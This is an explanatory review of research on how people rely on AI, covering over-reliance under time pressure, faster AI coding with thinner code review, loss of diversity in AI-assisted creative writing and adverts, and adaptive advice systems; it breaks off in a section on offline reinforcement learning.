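Time pressure makes each check harder to justify. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating them. The best medicine scored one point, a second that also worked scored half a point, and the others scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it averaged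 0.7 points per alien.

In their first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in every other block. After working with timers, people kept up much the same pace without them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them. One timer counted down the 20 minutes, and another showed a suggested 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red when that time ran out.

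Some participants saw the AI's advice and a short explanation with the puzzle ("advice first"). Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer ("answer first", a cognitive forcing function). A third group got a random mix of advice first, answer first and no advice, and a fourth worked without AI. In the table, accuracy is the average score, and over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

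| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No time pressure** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Mix | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **Time pressure** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mix | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or over-reliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who answered before seeing it (p = 0.02) and over-relied on it more (p = 0.04), but the difference in accuracy was not significant. Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). The timers also nearly halved the time people took, while average accuracy was only three points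 lower. People without AI sped up by a similar amount, but their average accuracy was 15 points lower.

Rushing people can make them follow an AI less rather than more. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, probably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

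### The price of a mistake

These figures allow a rough calculation of when answering first is worth the extra time. At 41 seconds a puzzle, someone with advice first completes about 88 puzzles an hour, of which about 65 are right and 23 wrong. At 55 seconds a puzzle, someone who answers first completes about 65, with 50 right and 16 wrong. Advice first therefore produces about 15 more right answers an hour and 7 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs *k* points, advice first does better as long as:

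$$k < \frac{65.0 - 49.7}{22.8 - 15.7} \approx 2.1$$

Showing people the AI's advice before they answer is the better design until the penalty for a mistake reaches about 2.1 times the reward for a right answer. Between about 2.1 and 3.2 times, it is better to have people answer before they see the advice. Above that, people lose points overall with either design and would do better to slow down or leave the puzzles to someone else.

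The calculation treats an average score of 74% as 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, so it counts each second-best medicine as half right and half wrong. It also assumes the measured accuracies are exact, although the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. If answering first were really five points more accurate, the break-even cost would fall to about 1.5. If the two designs were equally accurate, advice first would be better whenever the work was worth doing.

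The break-even point also depends on time pressure. Without timers, answering first took only three seconds longer, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 0.4. Those differences were not significant either, but they illustrate why a design that suits an unhurried worker may not suit a busy one.

The most important assumption is that there are always more puzzles to solve, and that each is worth as much as the last. A doctor with 100 patients can't use the time she saves to treat another 34. If the figures applied to her, seeing the AI's advice first would take about 68 minutes and leave 26 mistakes, while answering first would take about 92 minutes and leave 24. She would spend 23 extra minutes to prevent two mistakes, or nearly 12 minutes each. That is a good use of time for most medical decisions, so which design is better depends on what people do with the minutes they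 save.

The AI could also answer some puzzles alone, which takes no human time and scores 70%. Suppose people answered first on a random three-quarters of the puzzles and the AI answered the rest. The average time would be about 41 seconds and the accuracy 74.5%, about the same as using advice first on every puzzle. Checking every answer quickly may therefore be no better than checking some of them carefully. If people could pick out the riskier puzzles to check carefully, the results should be better still.

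### Who should slow down

Swaroop and colleagues also explored whether some people benefit more than others from answering first. They split participants into two equal groups by how often they over-relied. People who over-relied more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the last ten (p < 0.0001), so the tendency was stable at least within one session. Answers to personality questions did not significantly predict over-reliance, so a system would probably have to learn it from people's behaviour.

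The half of participants who over-relied less on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. Under time pressure, the other half also did better than people without AI, but not significantly better than the AI alone. Part of this difference is inevitable, because accepting wrong advice lowers a person's score. But much the same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped people by their over-reliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second.

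Among people in the mixed group who were under time pressure and tended to over-rely, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. People who over-relied less were about as accurate either way, and usually faster when they saw the advice first. This suggests that designers should reserve answering first for people who over-rely and for hard puzzles.

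The evidence for this is thin. The mixed group under time pressure had about 46 people, so the 15-point gain comes from roughly 23 people, and each of them saw each kind of advice on only about a third of the puzzles. Switching between designs may also change how people behave. Without time pressure, people over-relied on the AI more when its advice came first on only some puzzles than when it came first on all of them (p = 0.001). Adaptive systems would need to allow for this effect.

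### Faster coding and thinner review

In real work, people rarely know exactly how much harm a mistake will do, and saving one person time can create extra work for someone else. Software companies are useful for studying this because they record how much code people produce and who checks it. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

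Early estimates of AI's effect on developers' speed varied widely. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's much more capable coding agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI coding tools, so conditions there were unusually favourable for the tools to succeed.

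| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, partly because of other changes at the company. The researchers compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that developers who used AI as heavily as the company's developers did in April 2026 produced about 1.46 times as much as before. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers may simply use it more.

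Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with further use. The gain was also much smaller in older code (about 12%) than in code collections created since 2022 (44%). This may help explain the METR result, since the open-source projects in that trial were mature.

Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the pull requests got larger. The number of bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests, but He et al. can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

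The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving about twice as many for each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment as before, so a smaller share of the code got detailed feedback. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, after accounting for author, date and size.

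A developer who doesn't check her AI-written code saves time, but a colleague may have to find any mistakes. If she saves ten minutes and her reviewer spends fifteen more, the team loses five minutes even though she looks more productive. Measuring only her output would hide that loss, and a target based on her output would reward her for skipping the check.

The pattern also appears outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organizations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests both with and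 without signs of AI use.

Less human review may be a sensible response to better AI, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and a team that reads less of its code will notice fewer of them. To judge whether skipping a check is safe, a company needs its AI's error rate, which it can learn only by continuing to check some of the work. Checking a random sample of the changes it would otherwise approve unread would give a fair estimate.

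### How much of the extra output is useful

A company can also produce far more code without producing much more that its customers want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they also had agents that work on their own.

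The gain shrinks as the work gets closer to users. Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose 180%, projects 50% and released software 30%. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that human work limits the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that each needs the other to be useful. A standard formula with equal weights on AI effort *A* and human effort *H* shows what 0.25 implies:

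$$\text{output} = \left(0.5\,A^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If human and AI effort both start at 1, output is 1, and tripling the AI's effort raises output by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, not estimated from the data. But with an elasticity this low, more AI effort soon stops helping unless people can also do more.

The case for skipping checks to save time is weaker when extra right answers are worth less than the first ones. The break-even calculation for the puzzles assumed they were worth the same. Suppose instead that right answers are worth one point each for the first 50 an hour and half a point each after that, while the harm from each mistake stays the same. Checking then breaks even when a mistake loses about 1.1 points, rather than 2.1. If people have little use for the extra work, checking can be worthwhile even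 when mistakes do fairly little harm.

New apps may take time to find users, and some code, such as a repair that prevents a failure, is valuable without attracting any. The lack of growth in app use therefore does not prove that the extra code was worthless. He and colleagues also caution that their data do not show what the extra code was worth to the company.

### When faster work leaves less time for care

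Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) argue in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* that it can be rational for people not to use the time AI saves to check and improve their work. Their model of a scientist who works on one project after another draws on a theory of how animals decide when to leave one patch of food for the next.

The scientist first spends some time discovering how valuable a project is, and then drops it or develops it. Development begins with required work, such as making figures and formatting the paper. After that, she can choose to improve the paper with further experiments or analysis, but each additional week adds less than the one before. Her aim is to gain as much value as possible per week over many projects:

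$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average value gained per project}}{\text{average time spent per project}}$$

This rate, λ, is also what she could expect to gain by spending a week on other projects. She should keep improving a paper until another week would add less than λ. If AI makes her faster, λ rises and she has a stronger reason to stop early.

Suppose all papers are equally valuable, discovery and required work together take four weeks, and *b* weeks of improvement capture a share 1 − e^(−b) of a paper's possible value. The table shows the scientist's best choice in three cases.

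| | Discovery and required work | Time spent improving | Share of possible value | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 86% | 8.8 |
| AI halves discovery and required work | 2 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 78% | 14.8 |
| AI doubles the speed of improvement | 4 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 91% | 10.0 |

In the second case, AI saves the scientist two weeks per paper, but she spends less time improving each one because she can start the next sooner. In the third case, she also spends less time on improvement but gets more done, so her papers are better. Duede and colleagues prove that these effects on quality hold generally in their model. Faster discovery or required work makes scientists develop each paper less thoroughly, while faster improvement makes them develop it more thoroughly.

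Scientists become more selective about which projects they publish when discovery gets faster, because they give up less by dropping a project to look for a better one. But faster required work makes them less selective, because weaker results become worth writing up.

Checking an AI's work is one way of improving it, so the model suggests that people will check less when a tool only produces drafts faster, and more when it makes mistakes easier to find. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments, for example, made mistakes easier to find. The thinner reviews that He and colleagues observed are consistent with the prediction about faster drafts, but they don't test the model, because the company had also set a target that rewarded volume.

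Duede and colleagues assume that AI saves time without adding errors, and that scientists' incentives stay the same. Real AI makes mistakes, so checking would be more valuable than in their model. Journals and employers could also change the incentives by giving more credit for a few thorough papers than for many thin ones.

Less thorough work can still be worthwhile. In the second row of the table, the scientist gains about 54% more value per week than she did without AI, although each paper is less complete. Whether science as a whole gains depends on the burden her extra papers place on other people. Each of her six additional papers a year takes up the time of editors, peer reviewers and readers, and Duede and colleagues report that growing numbers of submissions are already straining peer review.

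## How reliance on AI affects creative work

The usual measures of appropriate reliance only work when an answer is right or wrong. Suppose a novelist has drafted a story about a lighthouse keeper that opens with a storm, and an AI suggests opening with the keeper finding a stranger's coat on the rocks. Neither opening is right or wrong, so her choice doesn't fit any of the four outcomes used to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

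Suppose a writer opens her story with a storm, and an AI suggests opening with a stranger's coat. A researcher could count her reliance as good if she picks the opening that a panel of readers prefers, but she may well combine the two by putting the coat into her storm. The suggestion may also change what she wants the story to be about, so her first draft is a poor record of what she would have chosen. The value of an opening depends on what other people write, whereas a diagnosis is correct however many doctors reach it. The stranger's coat loses its appeal if fifty entrants to the same competition use it.

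Some parts of a creative work can be right or wrong, so people can over-rely on AI for them just as they can in other tasks. For example, an AI might give the wrong battery life in a camera advert, and the copywriter might leave it in.

In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose tying trust to what authors expect from the AI: original ideas, and text or images that match their intentions with little prompting. Researchers could measure the gap between expectation and result. An author who expects ideas to rate 7 out of 10 for originality, and afterwards rates them 4, has over-trusted the AI by three points. This measure doesn't require a correct answer, but Kim and colleagues have not tested it. It would also miss the reliance of an author who expects dull ideas, gets them and uses them anyway, because the gap would be zero.

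### Quality, diversity and authorship

Studies of creative work measure at least three outcomes: the quality of each work, the diversity across many works, and the maker's sense of authorship, meaning how much she feels the work is her own. A change that improves one can harm another.

Suppose three people each write a short story, first alone and then with an AI. Readers rate each story out of 10. Two other numbers measure how much each story is about the sea and how much it is about family.

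| | Alone: quality | Alone: sea, family | With AI: quality | With AI: sea, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 4 | 1, 0 | 7 | 4, 3 |
| Writer 2 | 6 | 0, 1 | 7 | 3, 4 |
| Writer 3 | 8 | 3, 4 | 7 | 1, 1 |

Average quality rises from 6 to 7, but all three stories are now about the sea and family in similar proportions. Writers 1 and 2 have reason to be pleased, since each sees only that her own story has improved. An editor filling an anthology has less variety to choose from. An editor who will print only one story is also worse off, because the best story's quality has fallen from 8 to 7.

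Researchers measure this kind of similarity with text embeddings. An embedding model is a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Writers 1 and 2 score 0 when they work alone and (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 with AI. The average over all three pairs rises from 0.47 when they work alone to 0.98 with AI.

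Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and no single number stands for "sea" or "family". Subject, wording and style affect some models' embeddings more than others', so two models can give different results for which texts are alike. Some similarity is harmless. For example, two adverts for the same camera should both mention its zoom lens.

### Early findings on sameness

Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported the pattern in this example. Stories by people who received ideas from an AI were individually more creative but more like one another. Meincke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about brainstorming by reanalysing ideas that people had produced with ChatGPT in earlier experiments. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research across several fields and describes the same trade-off between individual and collective creativity.

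Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, give two reasons why such experiments might overstate the problem. Many did not reward people for being different, so people had little reason not to accept the AI's first suggestion and finish quickly. Most also restricted the AI to one job, such as supplying ideas or completing sentences, whereas people normally go back and forth with a chatbot and edit its output.

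### Rewarding originality

Jo and Raghavan therefore ran two randomized trials of writing with an AI chatbot, GPT-5 mini. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. They spent up to five minutes planning without AI and then had 20 minutes to write. In the second, 400 people had nine minutes to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with given features. In each trial, half of the participants could use the chatbot however they liked, but they had to send it at least one message. They could ignore its reply. The others wrote without AI.

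The researchers also randomly varied the condition for earning a bonus. They told half the participants that they were competing with many others and that only the most original entries would earn a bonus. They told the other half that everyone whose work met a standard of technical quality would earn one. For stories, the standard was clear organization and correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. For pitches, it was accurate, complete information and clear writing. Each trial thus had four groups, with 50 people per group for the stories and 100 for the pitches.

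They compared the texts within each group using seven embedding models, because no single model is standard. The table gives results from one popular model. Each figure shows how much more similar AI-assisted texts were to one another than texts by people who wrote alone for the same reward were.

| | First full draft by the AI | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality rewarded | +0.221 | +0.043 |
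| Stories, technical quality rewarded | +0.196 | +0.062 |
| Pitches, originality rewarded | +0.157 | +0.030 |
| Pitches, technical quality rewarded | +0.173 | +0.117 |

All of these differences are significant at the 5% level except the 0.030 for pitches, which falls just short. The AI's drafts were very similar to each other, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Participants then removed much of this similarity through editing and further requests. The final pitches kept 68% of the extra similarity in the AI's drafts when the bonus rewarded technical quality, but only 19% when it rewarded originality.

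Across both trials and all seven models, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. This was true in 12 of 14 comparisons when the bonus rewarded technical quality and 7 of 14 when it rewarded originality. The comparisons are not independent, because the same texts were compared using all seven models, but they make it unlikely that the result depends on one model's quirks.

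The originality reward made AI-assisted pitches significantly more diverse on six of the seven models. For stories, most estimates also showed an increase, but none was significant at the 5% level. Among people who wrote alone, the reward made little difference to the diversity of stories but significantly increased the diversity of pitches on three models. Jo and Raghavan also tested whether the reward had a larger effect on people with AI. For pitches, an analysis they had not planned in advance found a larger effect on three models. For stories, they found a larger effect on none. Even with the reward, the work of people using AI was not as diverse as that of people who wrote alone.

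Word choice recovered more fully than content. In the final stories, measures of shared words and phrases showed no remaining effect of AI, but embeddings still showed one. Participants seem to have changed the wording of the AI's drafts more than their structure or style. The trial probably also understates how much AI can narrow the range of stories, because everyone had to plan theirs before the chatbot was available, and planning is the stage where Doshi and Hauser found their effect.

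The reward for originality was scarce and competitive, while the other reward was open to anyone who met the standard. The instructions for the stories also described a competition to half the participants and a writing class to the other half. Competition may have made people try harder to stand out, whatever the criterion. The trials show that these differences together increased the diversity of pitches, but they can't separate the effect of each.

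### Keeping less of the AI's text

Jo and Raghavan measured how much people relied on the AI with an adoption score, the share of runs of consecutive words in the final text that had first appeared in one of the AI's replies. They left out runs that the participant had already typed in the request, and used runs of ten words for stories and three for the shorter pitches. A 300-word story contains 291 runs of ten words. If its author copies one 100-word passage from the AI, 91 of those runs match and her adoption score is 31%.

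This score measures copied text, so a writer who takes the AI's plot but rewrites every sentence would score close to zero. A second measure, which also counts close paraphrases, gave similar rankings but could also miss a borrowed plot. Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for the quality of the copied text.

People rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's text than people rewarded for technical quality. For pitches, the median score for text kept was 67% in the originality group and 87% in the technical quality group. People rewarded for originality still used the chatbot. In the story trial, people with below-median scores sent almost three requests each on average, and often asked for a full draft before writing most of the story themselves.

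Extra time spent on requests to the AI seems to have done little to increase diversity. When originality earned the bonus, story writers spent up to 50% more time composing requests, without a matching gain in the diversity of their stories. Pitch writers spent barely more time on requests, but the diversity of their pitches increased much more. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people's own editing probably accounts for most of the recovered diversity.

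In the story trial, people with low adoption scores wrote stories about as diverse as those written without AI, while people with high scores wrote stories that were more alike. Adoption was not randomized, so it may not explain the difference. Confident writers, for example, may both copy less and have more unusual ideas. Heavy adopters also had more experience of writing with AI (1.84 compared with 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4), but the direction of cause is unclear here too. Experience may encourage people to rely on AI, or people who like its writing may use it more.

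### The loss in technical quality

Technical quality was somewhat lower when originality earned the bonus, with or without AI. Jo and Raghavan had a language model score each text from 2 to 8 on the two criteria that the technical-quality groups had seen. One person independently scored 40 of the stories and came within a point of the model on 39. Jo and Raghavan describe the loss as modest and report no significance test for it. Access to AI raised technical quality under both rewards.

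Careless writing doesn't seem to explain the whole gain in diversity. It could explain some of it, since there are more ways to write a muddled pitch than a clear one. But when the researchers compared only texts with the same score, pitches were still more diverse with the originality reward at every score from 5 to 8, as were stories at the two most common scores.

The trials do not show whether readers would have preferred the more original texts. A model scored the texts under instructions to ignore creativity, interest and emotional effect. A story can lose a point for its unusual structure and still be the one that people remember, so the trials measured a trade-off between diversity and conventional polish.

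The time savings were also small. Story writers with AI took 18.6 minutes on average, and those without it took 20.6. Reading and revising the AI's drafts took up much of the time they might have saved.

### Advertising teams

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to make adverts for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it could not submit an advert. Participants did not know in advance whether their partner was human. When asked afterwards, about 95% of those who had worked with the agent and answered the question said they had realized it was an AI.

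| Outcome | Effect of an AI partner instead of a human one |
|---|---|
| Adverts per person | +50% |
| Text quality (1–7) | +0.32 |
| Image quality (1–7) | −0.14 |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking (1–7) | no significant difference |
| Distance of an advert's text from the group's average text | −0.094 |
| Share of the text work the partner did | 58%, compared with 50% |
| Messages sent per person | +56% |
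| Direct edits to the text per person | −73% |

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner mostly told it what to do instead of editing the text themselves. The productivity figure is easy to misread because it compares one person working with AI to each member of a human pair. The reported totals imply about 5.8 adverts for a person with AI and about 7.7 for a pair, so an employer who replaces the second person with an AI gets fewer adverts but pays fewer people. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

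The lack of a group of people working alone also makes the result on diversity harder to interpret. Texts by human-AI teams were more alike than texts by human pairs, as measured by their distance from their group's average (p < 0.001). One reason may be that 1,258 people all worked with the same model, while everyone in a human pair had a different partner. But human pairs also had two people's experience to draw on, so part of the gap may come from losing the second person. In that case, texts by people working alone might also have been more alike than those by human pairs.

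Ju and Aral compared people in human-AI teams who delegated more or less of the text work to the agent. Those who delegated more had better text (a difference of 0.30 points between delegating none and all of the work), but it was less diverse. There was no significant difference in image quality. They also submitted fewer adverts, perhaps because they were less engaged. These findings are all correlations, and delegation was measured by who did the editing, which is not quite the same as who wrote the words that remained in the final text.

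Results also varied with how people talked to the agent. Teams that kept their messages to the task tended to produce better text and images, and Ju and Aral report no loss of diversity among them. More sociable messages were associated with lower output and quality in human-AI teams but with higher output in human pairs. The messages may not have caused these differences, although Ju and Aral sometimes write as if they did. People who give an AI clear instructions may simply know better what they want.

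### Results in the field

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social media platform X in early 2025, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Adverts from the two kinds of team did equally well on average, with no significant difference in how often people clicked, the cost per click, or how long they looked at the report afterwards. The results are compatible with a click rate for human-AI teams anywhere from about 6% lower to about 4% higher.

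Each extra point in text quality on the seven-point scale went with a click rate about 3.5% higher and about 5.5% more viewing time. Ju and Aral estimate that by writing better text, human-AI teams gained about 1% in clicks and 2% in viewing time. They did not randomize text quality, so these estimates hold only if nothing else about the well-written adverts attracted attention. Better images went with cheaper clicks, by 18 cents on an average of $7.53, but this difference was only marginally significant, and lost even that significance once the analysis included the type of team. This evidence is too weak to show that the poorer images made clicks more expensive.

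The field experiment also could not detect most of the harm that similar adverts might do. The researchers divided the adverts among 400 separate campaigns, each with five adverts and its own set of postal areas, so hardly anyone would have seen enough of them to notice that they were alike. A company whose customers see its adverts every week, or see similar ones from its competitors, might get a different result. The finding about images may also be out of date, since the agent used models from 2024.

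### Authors who wanted to delegate less

Unlike either set of experiments, a small study by Kim and colleagues measured authorship closely. Its 16 participants, who all publish comics online, used ChatGPT to develop a storyline and design a character, and the image generator Midjourney to draw the character. After each step, they rated how much they had left to the AI on five levels, from accepting everything to not using it. They also said how they would like to use it in future.

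At least half of the authors at every step accepted the AI's work whole or with slight changes. But in 28 of the 48 cases (16 authors at three steps), they wanted a different level of delegation next time, and in 23 of those they wanted less. In nine cases, the change was large, from accepting the AI's work more or less as it was to using it only to evaluate their own ideas or not using it at all.

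Ten authors mentioned a loss of agency, and one said that she normally took time to brainstorm but this time went straight to a result. Ten found the AI's ideas unoriginal, and 13 complained about the work of refining prompts. Only the loss of agency is about authorship. The other two complaints are about tools from 2023, and a better AI might change many of those authors' minds. The authors worked on a set topic under a time limit, and their plans for next time may not match what they later do.

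People who used the chatbot in the trials by Jo and Raghavan sounded more comfortable with using AI than the comic authors did. Most said they used it for first drafts that they then made their own, and even those who kept much of its text reported a sense of ownership. Unlike the comic authors, who have a style and a readership to protect, these online participants were writing one text for a fee.

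Writers' sense of authorship is therefore also a poor guide to how varied their stories are as a group. The heavy adopters felt that their stories were their own, but those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote alone. Writers can't notice this from their own work because they don't see what the AI gave others.

### Whether practice helps

In *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, Luan, Kim and Zhou studied pairs of a person and an AI over repeated rounds and found that the pairs did not automatically get better at creative work. According to Rice Business Wisdom's *What's the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?*, people may get an early boost, but lasting gains need what the researchers call idea co-development, in which the person and the AI exchange feedback and refine an idea over several turns.

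Without guidance, this exchange declined over the rounds, and the researchers see that decline as the main reason creativity stagnated. When they instructed people in idea co-development, joint creativity improved over time. Kim and Luan's own account, IMD's *Why human-machine teams need deliberate design to be creative* (2026), recommends that people develop the AI's replies further and steer it away from the safe ideas it tends to settle on.

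This fits the finding that diversity came back as people edited and revised. However, the study measured how creative each pair's work was, not how much the work varied between pairs. Guidance that teaches everyone the same routine could increase creativity without increasing variety.

### Narrow work and well-placed trust

There is fairly good evidence that relying heavily on AI can make creative work less varied. In the trials by Jo and Raghavan, people randomly given access to AI wrote texts that were more alike. Randomly changing how people were rewarded reduced both copying and similarity among the pitches. People who kept more of the AI's text also tended to produce more ordinary work, though this evidence is only correlational. The evidence on quality is more favourable to AI, which is consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where human-AI teams did relatively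 better on creation tasks than on decisions.

These experiments don't show that calibrating trust harms creativity, because none of them randomly varied how well people's trust matched what the AI could do. The reward for originality changed people's goals. Someone with an accurate view of the AI would sensibly copy from it when paid for polish and avoid copying when paid for originality, so reliance here could change without any change in trust.

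Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring calibration. They classed an author as over-trusting the AI when her reliance on its output did not match her own judgement of its quality. Seven of the 16 authors over-trusted it with the storyline, and four of those seven then wanted to delegate less. But the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether over-trust made the comics worse or more alike. Kim and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing functions to creative tools, but they did not test this.

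Calibrated trust may not prevent people's work from becoming more alike, because diversity is lost when many people make the same sensible choice. In the example of three writers, each could know exactly how good the AI's suggestions were and be right to use them, yet their work could still become more similar.

The advertising experiment provides tentative evidence of this. When people praised the agent's work in the chat, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points in the surrounding minutes, whereas praise for a human partner had no significant effect. Ju and Aral interpret this as people discovering what the agent was good at and then giving it more of the work. If they are right, well-placed trust helped make the adverts better written and more uniform. But nobody checked whether the praise was deserved, and people may praise an AI because they have already decided to leave the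 work to it.

In creative work, what a person is calibrated about may matter more than how well calibrated she is. A writer can accurately judge how good a suggestion is without knowing how many others have received it. Telling her that 40 of 100 writers got much the same plot would give her a reason to change it, even if she thinks it is excellent.

### A direct test of calibration

An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning writers to five groups:

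1. People who write alone.
2. People who write with an AI and get no information about it.
3. People who also see how readers have rated the AI's suggestions on similar tasks.
4. People who see those ratings and how common each suggestion is among other writers.
5. People who get no information, but whom the researchers encourage to keep about as much AI text as the third group does.

Before using a suggestion, each participant with AI would estimate how highly readers would rate it and how many other writers had received something similar. Comparing these estimates with the true figures would show whether the information had calibrated people's trust, which a change in copying alone can't show. Readers who don't know which group a text comes from would rate its quality and originality. The researchers would also measure how similar the texts were, how long people took and how far they felt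 the work was their own.

The experiment would have to be larger than the story trial. Jo and Raghavan had 50 people in each group and estimated that the originality reward changed the similarity of stories by 0.023 on the popular model. If that is the true effect, the experiment would need at least 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

If the third group wrote better texts than the second, but the texts were more alike, knowing the AI's quality would reduce creative variety. The fifth group's results would show whether this happened simply because writers kept more of the AI's text. If the fourth group wrote as well as the third but with more variety, telling writers how common an idea is would solve the problem without requiring them to trust the AI less.

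## Designs that try to serve several goals at once

Many interventions change how people treat all of an AI's advice, right or wrong. So cognitive forcing made people more accurate on the meals where the AI was wrong, but somewhat less accurate where it was right. To escape this trade-off, a design has to treat good and bad advice differently, make checking quicker, or give each case to the person or the AI, whichever handles it better. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but have rarely measured accuracy, time and creative work in the same experiment.

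### Advice only when it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) describe a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the user's decision. The system and the user also interact in both directions.

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions. On 60 hard ones, advice raises her accuracy from 60% to 80%. On the other 40, advice distracts her and lowers her accuracy from 90% to 80%. She gets 72 right with no advice and 80 with advice on everything. If the system shows advice only on the hard decisions, she gets 84 right and reads 40 fewer recommendations.

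In a large experiment, Noti and Chen found that their system gave advice when people needed it, and that people made significantly better decisions with it than with fixed advice. They also report that the system helped people learn, preserved their existing strengths, and made them respond more positively to the advice. Few designs are reported to improve accuracy, skill and acceptance together. The experiment covered decisions, so it provides no evidence about creative work.

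Users may also learn to treat the absence of advice as approval. If they know the system gives advice when they are probably wrong, they may stop double-checking their work when it gives none, even when it has failed to predict their mistake. This habit would take time to develop, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

### Learning which help to give

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes up a related question, which is what kind of help to give each person at each moment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time. "Offline" means that it learns from records of people who have already worked with an AI, so it doesn't have to experiment on new users. Such a system has three parts:

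- The state is what the system knows before it acts, including facts about the person and the situation. It could include how well she has done so far and how unsure the AI is.
- The action is the type of help, such as a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, or nothing.
- The reward is a number that measures how well things turned out.

The researchers applied the method to two objectives, the accuracy of the decisions people made with the AI and the improvement in people's own skill. Anyone who wants both from one system needs an exchange rate between them. A simple version is:

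$$\text{value of help} = \text{chance of a right decision now} + w \times \text{gain in unaided accuracy}$$

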